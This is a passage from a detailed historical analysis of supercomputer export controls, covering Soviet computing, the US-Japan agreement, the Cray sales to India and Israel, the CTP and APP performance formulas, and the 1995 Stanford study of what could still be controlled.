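Wolcott blames the lag mainly on central planning. A supercomputer needs thousands of parts from many industries, and in the Soviet Union a single factory often made a critical part. If that factory fell behind, the designers could wait, lobby a ministry or make the part themselves. A difficult new product also put factory managers' production targets at risk. Soviet projects commonly took five to ten years. Wolcott thinks a cycle of two to four years would have let designers test ideas and abandon bad ones much sooner.

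The Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev designed the ES-2701, a parallel computer, and a version with 48 processors passed its state tests in 1987. The factory in Penza was reluctant to produce it because academics had designed it and few customers wanted one. The ministry then moved production to Minsk, although the engineers had written the production documents for Penza's equipment. The machine also depended on an ES mainframe to feed it data, which was so slow that loading a problem could take a large share of the time needed to solve it. The project ended with three prototypes.

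Another parallel computer, the PS-2000, did much better under the same system. Its designers used parts that were already in production, worked closely with the factory and had support from senior officials. Soviet industry could therefore build a fast computer in quantity if the design required little that was new. The El'brus and the Red Cray needed new components from several industries at once, and each late component delayed the whole machine.

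The embargo may still have had an effect. Wolcott also writes that security policies in both East and West forced Soviet designers to depend on inadequate domestic suppliers. The Soviet authorities themselves forbade designers to use Western components. When Moscow relaxed some of its prohibitions around 1990, more institutes began building parallel machines from Western microprocessors. India had no advanced chip industry, but by 1992 it had used imported chips to build a 1.5-gigaflops computer, nominally faster than the Soviet MKP. Better access to chips would probably have helped Soviet designers in the late 1980s. It would have helped less in the 1970s, before microprocessors were powerful enough for this kind of machine.

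Estimates of the embargo's effect are rough. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls and so was judging his own programme, said in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Hanson, who had no such stake, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The embargo was already 15 years old when the BESM-6 came close to the world standard, which suggests that it was not the only cause of the American lead. But it may have become more damaging as computers came to depend on chips, which require specialised equipment and very pure materials from many suppliers.

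Lind and Mastanduno argue that COCOM did not keep key technologies out of the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet economy failed to absorb what it obtained. Their argument is compatible with the Stanford study because their evidence concerns chips, production equipment and machine tools, including the milling machines from Toshiba, while the study covers complete supercomputers. A smuggler could carry chips out in a suitcase, but installing a Cray required its manufacturer's help. Wolcott's explanation fits with both because it addresses why Soviet industry could not build its own supercomputers. The embargo could keep American supercomputers away from Soviet scientists even if central planning was the reason they had no good Soviet ones.

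Wolcott and Goodman worked on both the Stanford study and the 1994 paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. It is harder to determine how many supercomputers the Soviet Union would have bought if it had been allowed to. Even a few dozen Crays would have transformed its scientific computing without any reform of its factories. In the early 1990s, Goodman, Levin and colleagues found that the main obstacles to buying Western workstations in Russia were price and lack of maintenance, and that export controls mattered little. But Russia's economy was then collapsing, whereas the Soviet government of 1980 had more money and treated fast computers as a national priority.

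## Supercomputer safeguards in the 1980s and the disputes over Cray

COCOM's embargo applied only to communist countries. Cray Research needed an American licence to sell a supercomputer to India or Israel, but it did not need approval from the COCOM committee in Paris. This limit hardly mattered until the early 1980s, when Japanese companies began to make supercomputers too and a buyer refused by the United States could try to buy from them.

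### The agreement with Japan

The American and Japanese governments closed this gap in 1984 by agreeing to coordinate their supercomputer exports. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the agreement as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly to stop nuclear weapons and similar arms from spreading to more countries. For seven years it covered about ten named models, plus any new computer that exceeded 100 megaflops. According to Goodman and colleagues, the Commerce Department published no rules in this period and settled the conditions of each sale informally with the manufacturer.

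American manufacturers thought the decisions arbitrary. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), they also complained that Japan enforced the agreement less strictly, which let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to Americans. The two industries competed but also depended on each other. FCCSET, a US government committee that monitored the supercomputer industry, noted that a large share of the chips in a Cray came from Japan and that their main supplier, Fujitsu, was likely to become Cray's chief foreign competitor.

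The United States and Japan first amended the agreement in 1986. That November they settled ground rules for competing to sell India a supercomputer. By the end of December the United States was complaining that Japan had broken them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

In the next amendment, the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, a unit roughly comparable to megaflops. McLoughlin and Fergusson date this change to 1990, while Goodman and colleagues place the negotiations between March and June 1991. Each government now had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. President Bush's press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, said that countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have to accept strict safeguards, and that the two governments would consult before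 each sale to them. The two governments also hoped to recruit several European governments, because the agreement did not bind European companies, which were preparing to enter the business.

From 1992 the American rules had five levels of safeguard. Sales between the United States and Japan needed none, and sales to close allies such as Britain and France needed very little. South Korea and Sweden had to accept a safeguard plan. Other buyers also needed a certificate from their own government. Countries such as Iran faced every requirement and were still likely to be refused.

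In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but the amended agreement of 1994 set it at 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japanese protests, while Johnston credits lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in Washington. Both could have contributed.

By 1995 the Pentagon was proposing a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article in the Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that in July the State Department suggested ending the agreement unless Japan accepted a much higher threshold. Its writer opposed the change and had obtained a copy of the department's memo. The American government was now pressing Japan to relax controls that American companies had once accused it of applying too loosely.

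### What a safeguard plan required

A buyer in a country of concern had to sign a safeguard plan before the exporter could get a licence. Officials and manufacturers negotiated the early plans case by case. Typical conditions were 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, and limits on who could enter the room. The Commerce Department later published a standard text, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. That version dates from after April 2006, so its details may differ from those of the 1980s. It has these main terms:

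- The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, for chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles and drones that could deliver them. It also promises not to move, resell or expand the machine without American permission.
- The buyer's security staff approve each user and control the passwords. Citizens of six countries, including Iran and North Korea, may not enter the room or run programs without American permission. Nobody may run programs from another site unless Commerce agrees.
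- The same staff arrange round-the-clock monitoring. They inspect programs when necessary and remove any that break the licence conditions.
- Software records who uses the computer, and the buyer keeps the logs for at least two years.
- American officials may inspect the site at short notice, analyse any program, and check the logs and the users. The exporting company may also send inspectors.
- The buyer immediately reports any breach of security, or suspicion of one, to the exporter.

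Under the plan, someone who can load a new program counts as having access to the computer, but a bank clerk who enters transactions into an approved program does not. This distinction let commercial buyers serve thousands of customers without vetting each one.

The penalties were weak. A person who misused a password would lose it, but the standard text contains no fine and gives the United States no right to take the computer back. The buyer's larger risk was probably losing the seller's maintenance or U.S. approval for the next machine. The plan also relied on the buyer's own staff to monitor the buyer, and the negotiations with India showed how much the two sides could disagree about this arrangement.

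American regulations still require a safeguard plan for some exports of high-performance computers, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules.

### India's weather computer

In 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told President Reagan over tea in New York that India needed a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Reagan agreed, although the National Security Council and other agencies tried to dissuade him. The journalist Chintan Girish Modi (2025) retells this story in *Truth bombs about climate change* from the memoir of Jagadish Shukla, the Indian meteorologist who later set up the computer.

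India did need a supercomputer for weather forecasting. Indian officials said that one could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower machines took more than 150 hours, so over six of the ten days would pass before the forecast was ready. American officials mainly worried that Soviet engineers might get to study the machine, because India bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, and that it could help India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, to design a better one.

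The United States and India were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, but India rejected both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. The two countries reached a tentative, secret agreement in December 1986, and The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the Americans had dropped both demands.

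India wanted at least two recent machines and preferred the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. N. Seshagiri, who ran the government's computer development, said that India would not pick through America's "garbage pit". In March 1987 the United States offered a less powerful model. An Indian official told Reuters that if the reports were right, Washington had "not been sensitive to Indian concerns".

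India accepted the one-processor X-MP/14. That October, days before Gandhi visited Washington, the two governments signed an agreement covering the sale and another setting guidelines for future exports. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million, though Shukla remembers about $10 million. Until then, Cray had sold this model only to Western allies of the United States and to the Arabian-American Oil Company.

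A member of the Indian parliament asked why the government had bought an inferior computer. A minister replied that the United States did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable", but that the X-MP/14 met India's needs and used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). Gandhi had been less satisfied in private, writing to Reagan that October that he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987). If the minister was right about the processors, the refusal kept no technology from India and only limited how much computing it could do on one machine.

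The safeguards were much stricter than the reports of 1986 had suggested. Fences and guards with rifles surrounded the building in Delhi. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, and Shukla was the one person of Indian origin allowed in. He called these conditions humiliating at a public discussion of his book, according to ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*. His account dates from decades later, but other sources support it. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* reports that the machine remained under direct American security until 1994. In Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, a former official of the Indian space agency recalls an American-appointed gatekeeper who watched who came in and what they ran.

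There is some evidence that the controls worked. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that engineers had tried to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and that the Americans had kept them out. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Cray's representatives cited the incident as proof that the company's safeguards were sound. But these engineers had asked openly, so the incident is little help in judging whether an authorised user could have hidden a weapons calculation among the forecasts.

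The controls also kept civilian work off the Cray. The space agency needed to turn satellite radar data into images, which took eight hours per scene on its own equipment, but it did not use the Cray because of the gatekeeper.

### The second Cray and PARAM

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another Cray, also for about $10 million. Cray built it around 1990. American agencies then argued for two years about how to prevent its use in designing nuclear weapons or missiles. An opinion article in The Washington Post warned that the institute was studying stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. Three months later the computer was still in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff were using it to test spare parts. No other buyer wanted it because its design was 11 years old.

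By then India had built its own supercomputer, the PARAM. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government laboratory in Pune, made it by linking up to 256 ordinary processors. People in the field often attribute the project to an American refusal. Kuvelkar (2019), in *C-DAC's PARAM*, writes that the government founded the laboratory in 1988 when the United States denied India a Cray for weather forecasting.

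The United States refused to sell India the Cray X-MP/24 but sold it the X-MP/14. The failed sale to Bangalore cannot have started C-DAC's supercomputer project, because C-DAC had a prototype in 1990 and a full machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

Vijay Bhatkar, who led the work, gives a more precise account in Katdare's interview, *Dr. Vijay Bhatkar*. He says the United States agreed to sell after long negotiations but set humiliating conditions, and that Gandhi then called on Indian scientists, in 1987, to build a supercomputer themselves. When Gandhi asked how long it would take, Bhatkar promised to finish in less time than India had spent trying to import a Cray, and for less than the cost of buying and installing one. C-DAC took three years and spent 370 million rupees, including the cost of setting up the laboratory, while an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million, according to Down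 To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993).

So the long delay, the weaker model and the armed guards probably persuaded Gandhi to pay for PARAM. It is less clear whether India would have built such computers anyway. A former C-DAC scientist said in 1996 that the National Aerospace Laboratories and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre had been developing their own machines for ten years. If so, they began after India asked for the X-MP/24 but before Washington refused it. Martin and Raghuram attribute the atomic centre's computer to the American ban on using a Cray for nuclear or space research. If they are right, Indian weapons scientists would have needed another computer even if the sale had gone smoothly.

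Resentment provided a motive to build a supercomputer, but C-DAC also needed suitable chips. It used transputers, English microprocessors designed to work together in large numbers, which the American embargo did not cover. Ten years earlier, it could not have bought a suitable chip from anyone.

PARAM's quality is disputed. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore and sold for $350,000. The space agency used an eight-processor version to cut its radar processing from eight hours per scene to 40 minutes. The weather forecasters had more trouble. An engineer who had helped move their program from the Cray to PARAM, and had since joined Cray's parent company, said the results were inexact and the speed unreliable. Bhatkar answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met its targets. In 1996 both the weather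 centre and the atomic centre were planning to buy new Crays, which suggests the Indian machines had not fully replaced Crays.

American exporters and arms controllers drew opposite lessons. Cray's director of international trade said the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that campaigned for strict controls, said the outcome vindicated the refusal. Others on his side argued that four years of delay had held back India's secret weapons work, but none of them could show that a weapons team had been waiting for the computer. The refusal also had one clear disadvantage for arms control, since India could use a PARAM for nuclear research, or sell one to Iran, without asking Washington.

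### Israel's universities and a secret site

Israel also had an undeclared nuclear programme and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1989 the United States refused to let Cray sell a supercomputer to the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, because the university did research on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States approved nine computers for Israeli universities at once. These details come from the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, which opposed the sales and relied partly on unnamed officials.

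The two fastest machines, a Cray rated at 5,225 MTOPS and an IBM at 6,796, were for Tel Aviv University. The Cray would serve a network that linked the country's main universities, including the Technion. The other seven computers were for individual universities and were rated at 1,071 to 1,421 MTOPS.

Five agencies disagreed about the sales for months. In the first vote on the Cray, Commerce and State were in favour, while Defense, Energy and ACDA were against. At the next level, Energy changed its vote to support the Cray but still opposed the smaller computers. It reasoned that a scientist working secretly on a bomb would be less likely to get caught using a small machine inside his own university than a large one that many people shared. The smaller computers were also below 1,500 MTOPS, the level at which a safeguard plan was required. The National Security Council approved the sales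 in November 1994.

Cray said that its employees would always have access to the computer and that committees of experts would check that Israel kept its promises. It admitted that it would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it if Israel broke those promises. If someone ran a large and suspicious calculation, the American government could ask the Israeli government for a copy of it.

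One official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". The licence allowed Israeli engineers to design aircraft, and even an expert could hardly tell a calculation of airflow over an aircraft from one for a missile. Too many people could also log on, because a network had users in several cities, whereas the guards in Delhi had controlled a single door.

Critics also asked how Washington could now refuse India, Pakistan or China. In January 1993, five days before he left office, President Bush had already cleared a Cray for China's weather service over objections from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*.

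The next Israeli case had no safeguards. Israel's Defence Ministry wanted a 2,625-MTOPS Cray for a secret site, where its intelligence services would use it to make and break codes. The Pentagon supplied money for the purchase. In October 1995 experts from five agencies voted against the sale because no American could enter the site to check how the machine was being used. The government then raised its definition of a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS. Slower machines no longer needed a safeguard plan, so officials approved the sale. *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, published in the Wisconsin Project's newsletter, *The Risk Report*, attributes this account to American officials and a Cray employee.

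The change of definition did not answer the experts' objection. They had objected because nobody could see how Israel used the computer, not because it was unusually fast, and the approval did not change that.

### Why the safeguards stopped working

Johnston thinks the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, while supercomputers were still rare and depended on their makers. Cray's engineers had to visit the Delhi machine anyway, and one set of guards could protect it. Such close supervision was expensive and caused resentment, but it was practical for a few computers in known buildings.

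By 1993 ordinary engineering workstations were exceeding the 195-MTOPS threshold, so rules written for supercomputers applied to companies that sold far more machines than Cray did. Posting an American at every installation would have been impractical. The newer machines also needed less help from the manufacturer, which removed a source of information and a means of pressure.

Computers also changed after inspectors first saw them. By May 1996 Israel had asked to double the speed of the Tel Aviv Cray to 10,425 MTOPS and to move the computing centre to another university. It also wanted to nearly double the speed of a DEC computer for use at the secret site. Each change required a new decision about who could use the computer and what they could run on it.

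Raising the threshold meant the government no longer had to supervise thousands of ordinary machines, which it could not have done well. It also removed safeguards from computers that officials still had specific reasons to worry about, such as the Cray at the secret site. A rule based on speed could not separate the two groups. A narrower rule could have kept safeguards for slower computers at weapons laboratories and closed military sites, though it would have worked only if exporters knew who their customers were.

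## How MTOPS measured a computer

Exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS rating from its specifications, without having to run the machine. They followed rules in the Export Administration Regulations to get a single figure, the composite theoretical performance (CTP), and compared it with the threshold for the buyer's country.

### Why the rules used a formula

A company has to know before it ships a computer whether it needs a licence, and an official who checks must reach the same answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) therefore requires that a rating be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and that it give a single number for each computer. A timed test cannot be independent of software, because in some cases better software alone can double the speed at which a computer runs an application.

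In the 1980s the Commerce Department's export office asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, whether benchmarks, which are standard programs for comparing computers, could replace one of the export office's formulas. In May 2000 a committee that advised Commerce considered Linpack, a widely used benchmark that solves large sets of equations. According to GAO, the committee objected that the result would change with the operating system, and that an exporter might not know which one the customer used. Some company representatives added that the industry would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers could find ways around any the government chose.

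CTP replaced the processing data rate, which COCOM's 1984 computer list used. The older measure combined a computer's speed in fixed-point arithmetic, mostly on whole numbers, with its speed in floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation and can be very large or very small, so physics simulations depend on them. The measure's definitions had evolved over 15 to 20 years, and NIST found that computer designs had become too varied for the definitions to be easily interpreted in one clear way. It also doubted that a good replacement would be simple to write. Commerce switched to CTP in August 1991.

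### From clock speed to MTOPS

The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the CTP calculation in a technical note on "computing elements". These are usually the arithmetic units inside a processor, so one chip may contain several.

The exporter first finds each element's calculating rate, R, from t, the time in microseconds that one operation takes. For a floating-point unit, R = 1/t, based on addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For a unit that handles only fixed-point numbers, R = 1/(3t), so a fixed-point addition counts for a third as much as a floating-point one that takes the same time. Many units are pipelined, meaning they start a new operation before finishing the last. For these, the exporter uses the rate reached once the pipeline is full.

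The second step adjusts for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers the element works on:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

The theoretical performance of the element is TP = R × L. L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits, and 1/2 at 16 bits. Halving the word length from 64 to 32 bits therefore lowers an element's rating by only a third.

Finally, the exporter adds up the elements, starting with the fastest:

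CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest element counts in full, and the rating of each other element is multiplied by a coefficient, C. If the elements share memory, C is 0.75. If they have separate memories, C is 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 for elements 33 to 64, 0.45 for elements 65 to 256 and 0.30 for any beyond that. To account for slow connections, the exporter also multiplies C by S/20, where S is the total speed of the element's data links in megabytes per second. This factor cannot exceed 1, and elements 2 to 12 are exempt from it if they rate above 50 MTOPS.

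A hypothetical processor runs at 150 million cycles per second and can complete one 64-bit floating-point addition, one 64-bit floating-point multiplication and one 32-bit whole-number addition in every cycle. Under the note, this processor counts as three elements.

| Element | R | L | TP | C | Contribution (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point addition | 150 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
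| Floating-point multiplication | 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.75 | 112.5 |
| Whole-number addition | 50 | 2/3 | 33.3 | 0.75 | 25 |
| **CTP** | | | | | **287.5** |

A computer with this one processor would have exceeded the 195-MTOPS supercomputer threshold in force until 1994.

When several of these processors share memory in one machine, every element in the added processors counts at 0.75, so each extra processor adds 250 MTOPS. A machine with six processors rates 1,537.5 MTOPS, just over the later threshold of 1,500. The rating grows almost in proportion to the number of processors because most of the elements in the first one were already counted at 0.75. Real machines followed the same pattern. GAO describes a chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS, expected in late 2000, and a four-chip computer rated at about 24,000.

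With separate memories the calculation has two stages. The exporter rates each processor as a group of three elements and then combines the groups, taking each group's coefficient from the position of its first element. For 64 processors with links of at least 20 megabytes per second, the sum is:

287.5 × (1 + 10 × 0.75 + 11 × 0.60 + 42 × 0.45) = 9,775 MTOPS

The next table shows how much the rating of the same 64 processors depends on the way they are connected.

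| Connection between the 64 processors | CTP (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| One shared memory | 16,038 |
| Separate memories, purpose-built links of 20 megabytes per second or more | 9,775 |
| Separate memories, purpose-built links of 10 megabytes per second | 5,355 |
| Ordinary local area network | 287.5 |

The last figure is the rating of a single processor. Under the note, exporters were not to add together the ratings of computers connected by a local area network, so a cluster rated no higher than one of the machines in it.

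### What the rating left out

CTP rated a processor as if it never had to wait. It assumed a full pipeline and, for many operations, numbers already in the processor's registers, the small stores next to its arithmetic units. But most of the numbers in a large problem are in main memory. To add two long columns of 64-bit numbers, the hypothetical processor must read 16 bytes and write 8 for every addition. At 150 million additions per second, it must move 3.6 gigabytes per second. If its memory can move only 360 megabytes per second, the processor runs at a tenth of its theoretical speed, but its rating is still 287.5 MTOPS.

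GAO concluded in December 2000 that MTOPS depended heavily, if not exclusively, on clock rate. It listed memory access times, interconnection methods and the speed of internal data paths as factors the measure ignored. That is slightly unfair on interconnection, since the formula's coefficients did rise with link speed, up to 20 megabytes per second. By 2001 the same control list also restricted equipment for connecting computers, starting at 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than 60 times the speed at which the coefficients stopped rising.

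The size of the resulting error is uncertain. In December 1997 officials, company representatives and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices and found that the performance of delivered systems could differ from the calculated figure by up to a factor of two. They still thought MTOPS worked for a single computing element, but they suggested modest changes for machines with many elements and a review of any measure every two years. By 2000 government and company experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid. The companies had a commercial interest in looser controls, but Defense and Energy officials, who had less reason to want them, told GAO the same.

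An error of a factor of two was small compared with the increases in the threshold, which rose almost eightfold in 1994 alone. It mattered more when regulators compared machines near the threshold, because the errors favoured some designs over others. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers relative to collections of scalar processors. Vector machines came closer to their theoretical speed on many scientific problems, but the CTP formula did not account for this.

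CTP also overstated the performance of ordinary chips. In the 1990s chipmakers added multimedia instructions, which handle several short numbers at once to speed up images and sound. A chip that can do either one 64-bit addition or two 32-bit additions per cycle has a 32-bit rate twice its 64-bit rate. Even after multiplying by L = 2/3, the 32-bit rating is a third higher than the 64-bit one, and the exporter had to use the higher figure. The Bureau found that counting short-word operations could overstate a system's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two.

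These chips also made CTP difficult to calculate, so it lost much of the simplicity that had justified using a formula. A modern processor may have many arithmetic units that cannot all run at once. To find the best combination, the exporter had to write out a sequence of instructions, starting with the slowest unit, and check which units were busy in each cycle. Sometimes this required confidential details of the chip's design, and even then, according to the Bureau's guide, experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value.

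GAO collected several proposed replacements for CTP. Counting processors would have been easier, but there was no agreed definition of a processor, and unusually fast ones would have needed special treatment. Another proposal, based on power consumption and the size of the computer's box, failed because two equally fast machines could have boxes of different sizes. The head of the Defense Department's supercomputing programme described a measure based on how fast data moved between processor and memory, which would have addressed a weakness of CTP and helped to distinguish traditional supercomputers from ordinary machines. The Bureau later objected that all the alternatives suggested since 1999 either raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data than CTP.

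### Adjusted peak performance

The measure that replaced CTP in American rules in April 2006, adjusted peak performance (APP), is much simpler. It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's clock frequency multiplied by the number of such operations it completes per cycle. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflops is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

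The hypothetical processor completes two of these operations per cycle, or 300 million per second, so its APP is 0.0003 × 0.3 = 0.00009 WT. Sixty-four of them rate 0.00576 WT whether they share memory or communicate over purpose-built links, because the formula no longer uses coefficients for memory and link speed.

The next table compares three real processors. The clock speeds, operations per cycle and APP values come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide. The CTP values come from applying the 2001 technical note to the same specifications and count only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

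| Processor | Type | Peak speed (gigaflops) | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Opteron, 2.6 GHz | ordinary microprocessor | 5.2 | 4,550 | 0.00156 |
| NEC SX-8 | vector | 16 | 14,000 | 0.0144 |
| Cray X1E | vector | 18 | 15,820 | 0.0163 |

The Cray processor rates about 3.5 times as high as the Opteron on CTP, which matches the ratio of their peak speeds, but more than ten times as high on APP. The 2006 rule set the main control level at 0.75 WT. A Cray X1E crosses that level with 47 processors, while a Cray XT3, which links Opterons through a purpose-built network, needs 481.

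APP's weights are averages, so they correct for the typical gap between theoretical and delivered speed in each class of machine but give an efficient non-vector computer the same weight as an inefficient one. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 0.9 for vector processors after comparing vector machines on important applications and Linpack. It called the 0.3 for other processors "a rough approximation" of how they performed relative to vector machines, and acknowledged that efficiency varied widely between existing high-performance computers. A processor counts as a vector processor only if it has vector instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each holding 64 or more numbers. The multimedia instructions in ordinary chips did not meet this definition, so those chips kept the lower weight.

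APP removed the inflation from short-word operations, and exporters could usually calculate it from published brochures. It was less useful for comparing machines with old records, because no constant converts MTOPS into weighted teraflops (WT). For several lesser thresholds, officials found a chip with a CTP close to the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. An old limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of a 1980s Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT.

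APP kept several of CTP's weaknesses. It was still a theoretical maximum that didn't account for memory speed. Exporters still had to assume that parts of a processor worked simultaneously if the manufacturer claimed so in a manual or brochure. If a manufacturer could unlock extra speed for a fee, the exporter rated the computer at its speed when shipped and recalculated only after the upgrade.

APP also kept the exclusion for ordinary networks. The SGI Altix 4700 could have up to 10,240 processors in 20 nodes connected by standard network equipment. The Bureau's guide rates the whole system at 0.983 WT, the same as one node of 512 processors. All 10,240 together would come to nearly 20 WT. The exclusion had a practical basis, since a seller cannot know how many machines a customer will later connect with equipment bought elsewhere. But it made APP, like the earlier measure, a poor guide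 to how much computing power a buyer could assemble.

APP measured only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it underrated computers built for other work. The Sun Fire T2000 was a server designed for whole-number calculations, and its eight cores all shared one floating-point unit. It rated 0.00011 WT, about a fourteenth of a single Opteron core. A chip that could not do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic scored zero, however fast it was at anything else. AI chips do much of their work on shorter numbers, and the current US rules for them use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP).

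Changing the formula did not solve the problem of fixed thresholds. The computer subpanel in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended an index that would follow advances in technology.

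## The Stanford studies of what could be controlled

Regulators had a formula for rating computers, but they could not use it to decide where to put the threshold. Until 1995, manufacturers complained, the agencies and the Japanese government bargained, and the threshold went up. Early that year, a working group under the National Security Council ordered a study in time for the next talks with Japan. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned it from Stanford University, and Goodman and colleagues published it in November as *Building on the Basics*. They wanted a method that other people could check and repeat every year, and had about three months to develop it and gather the data.

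### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a high-performance computer. Without one, nobody can solve them, or only in a badly degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. The computers have features that let governments and manufacturers control them effectively.

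There is no reason to control the machines unless there are important problems to solve with them and adversaries capable of doing so. Even then, the policy can't work if the machines are uncontrollable.

The premises also rest on the assumptions that speed is a computer's most important property and that a single number such as CTP can measure it. Another assumption is that adversaries cannot get similar computers from sources outside the controls. The last is that computers are what an adversary lacks. A supercomputer is little help in designing a fighter if the country's factories cannot build the aircraft.

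The Stanford researchers thought a strong case could be made that all three premises held during the Cold War. To see whether they still held, they looked for a range of workable thresholds. The lower bound was the lowest threshold governments could enforce, and the upper bound was the highest that would still cover at least one military application worth protecting. If the lower bound was above the upper bound, no threshold would work and the policy had lost its basis.

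### What made a computer uncontrollable

The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern could get despite the controls, either from its own laboratories or from a Western company that could not track its sales. By 1995 the Western machines were faster. Russian, Chinese and Indian engineers had made up for slow chips by using many at once, but Western manufacturers were now doing the same with better chips. Figures that GAO collected three years later are consistent with this. American officials put China's confirmed machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and one Energy Department official said that Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000.

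The machines that set the lower bound were symmetric multiprocessors, in which several processors share one memory. Nearly all the workstation companies had begun selling them since 1992, and in three years their performance had grown about a hundredfold. Goodman and colleagues listed the features that made such computers hard to control:

- They were small. An owner could move one easily and run it without special cooling or a purpose-built room.
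- Owners could expand them. On most models this meant switching the machine off, inserting processor boards and restarting it.
- The basic versions were cheap. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a model with two processors and $1.2 million for the same model with 18. Many universities and company departments could buy anything under about half a million dollars on their own authority.
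- Companies sold a lot of them. Estimates of the number at which a manufacturer would lose track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
- They passed through dealers. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, dealt directly only with large corporate customers.
- Owners soon replaced them. Two or three years after a model came out, it had a large second-hand market, and the maker might not know who had bought the old machines.

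The most powerful computers with these features in mid-1995 were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series. Both companies were confident they knew where nearly all of these machines were, but they could not know how many processors each one now contained, or therefore how fast it was.

On this basis, the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its first sale, once it had spread and a second-hand market had developed. The machines that would define the bound in 1997 were therefore already coming onto the market, which made the short-term forecast fairly solid. The two-year delay was less certain. Manufacturers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in those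 two years, so the study acknowledged that some models might be uncontrollable after only one year.

The studies left clusters of ordinary workstations out when calculating the lower bound. Nobody could control these clusters, so including them would have raised the bound. But their slow networks made them suitable for fewer problems, and including them would have meant treating them as equal to much more versatile machines.

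The Stanford researchers admitted that whether a computer was "uncontrollable" was partly a matter of opinion, since people would disagree about how much effort a control was worth. An official who was more worried about a particular sale would think more effort was justified, and would therefore count more machines as controllable.

### What the military applications needed

To set the upper bound, the authors had to find out how much computing power each military application needed. They reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, but the department's databases mostly recorded which computers programmes were using or hoped to buy. So they interviewed engineers and asked what was the least powerful computer that would do the job. They had time to do this for only a small fraction of the applications. The engineers also found the question strange, because they were used to asking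 for faster machines, and some of their answers were guesses.

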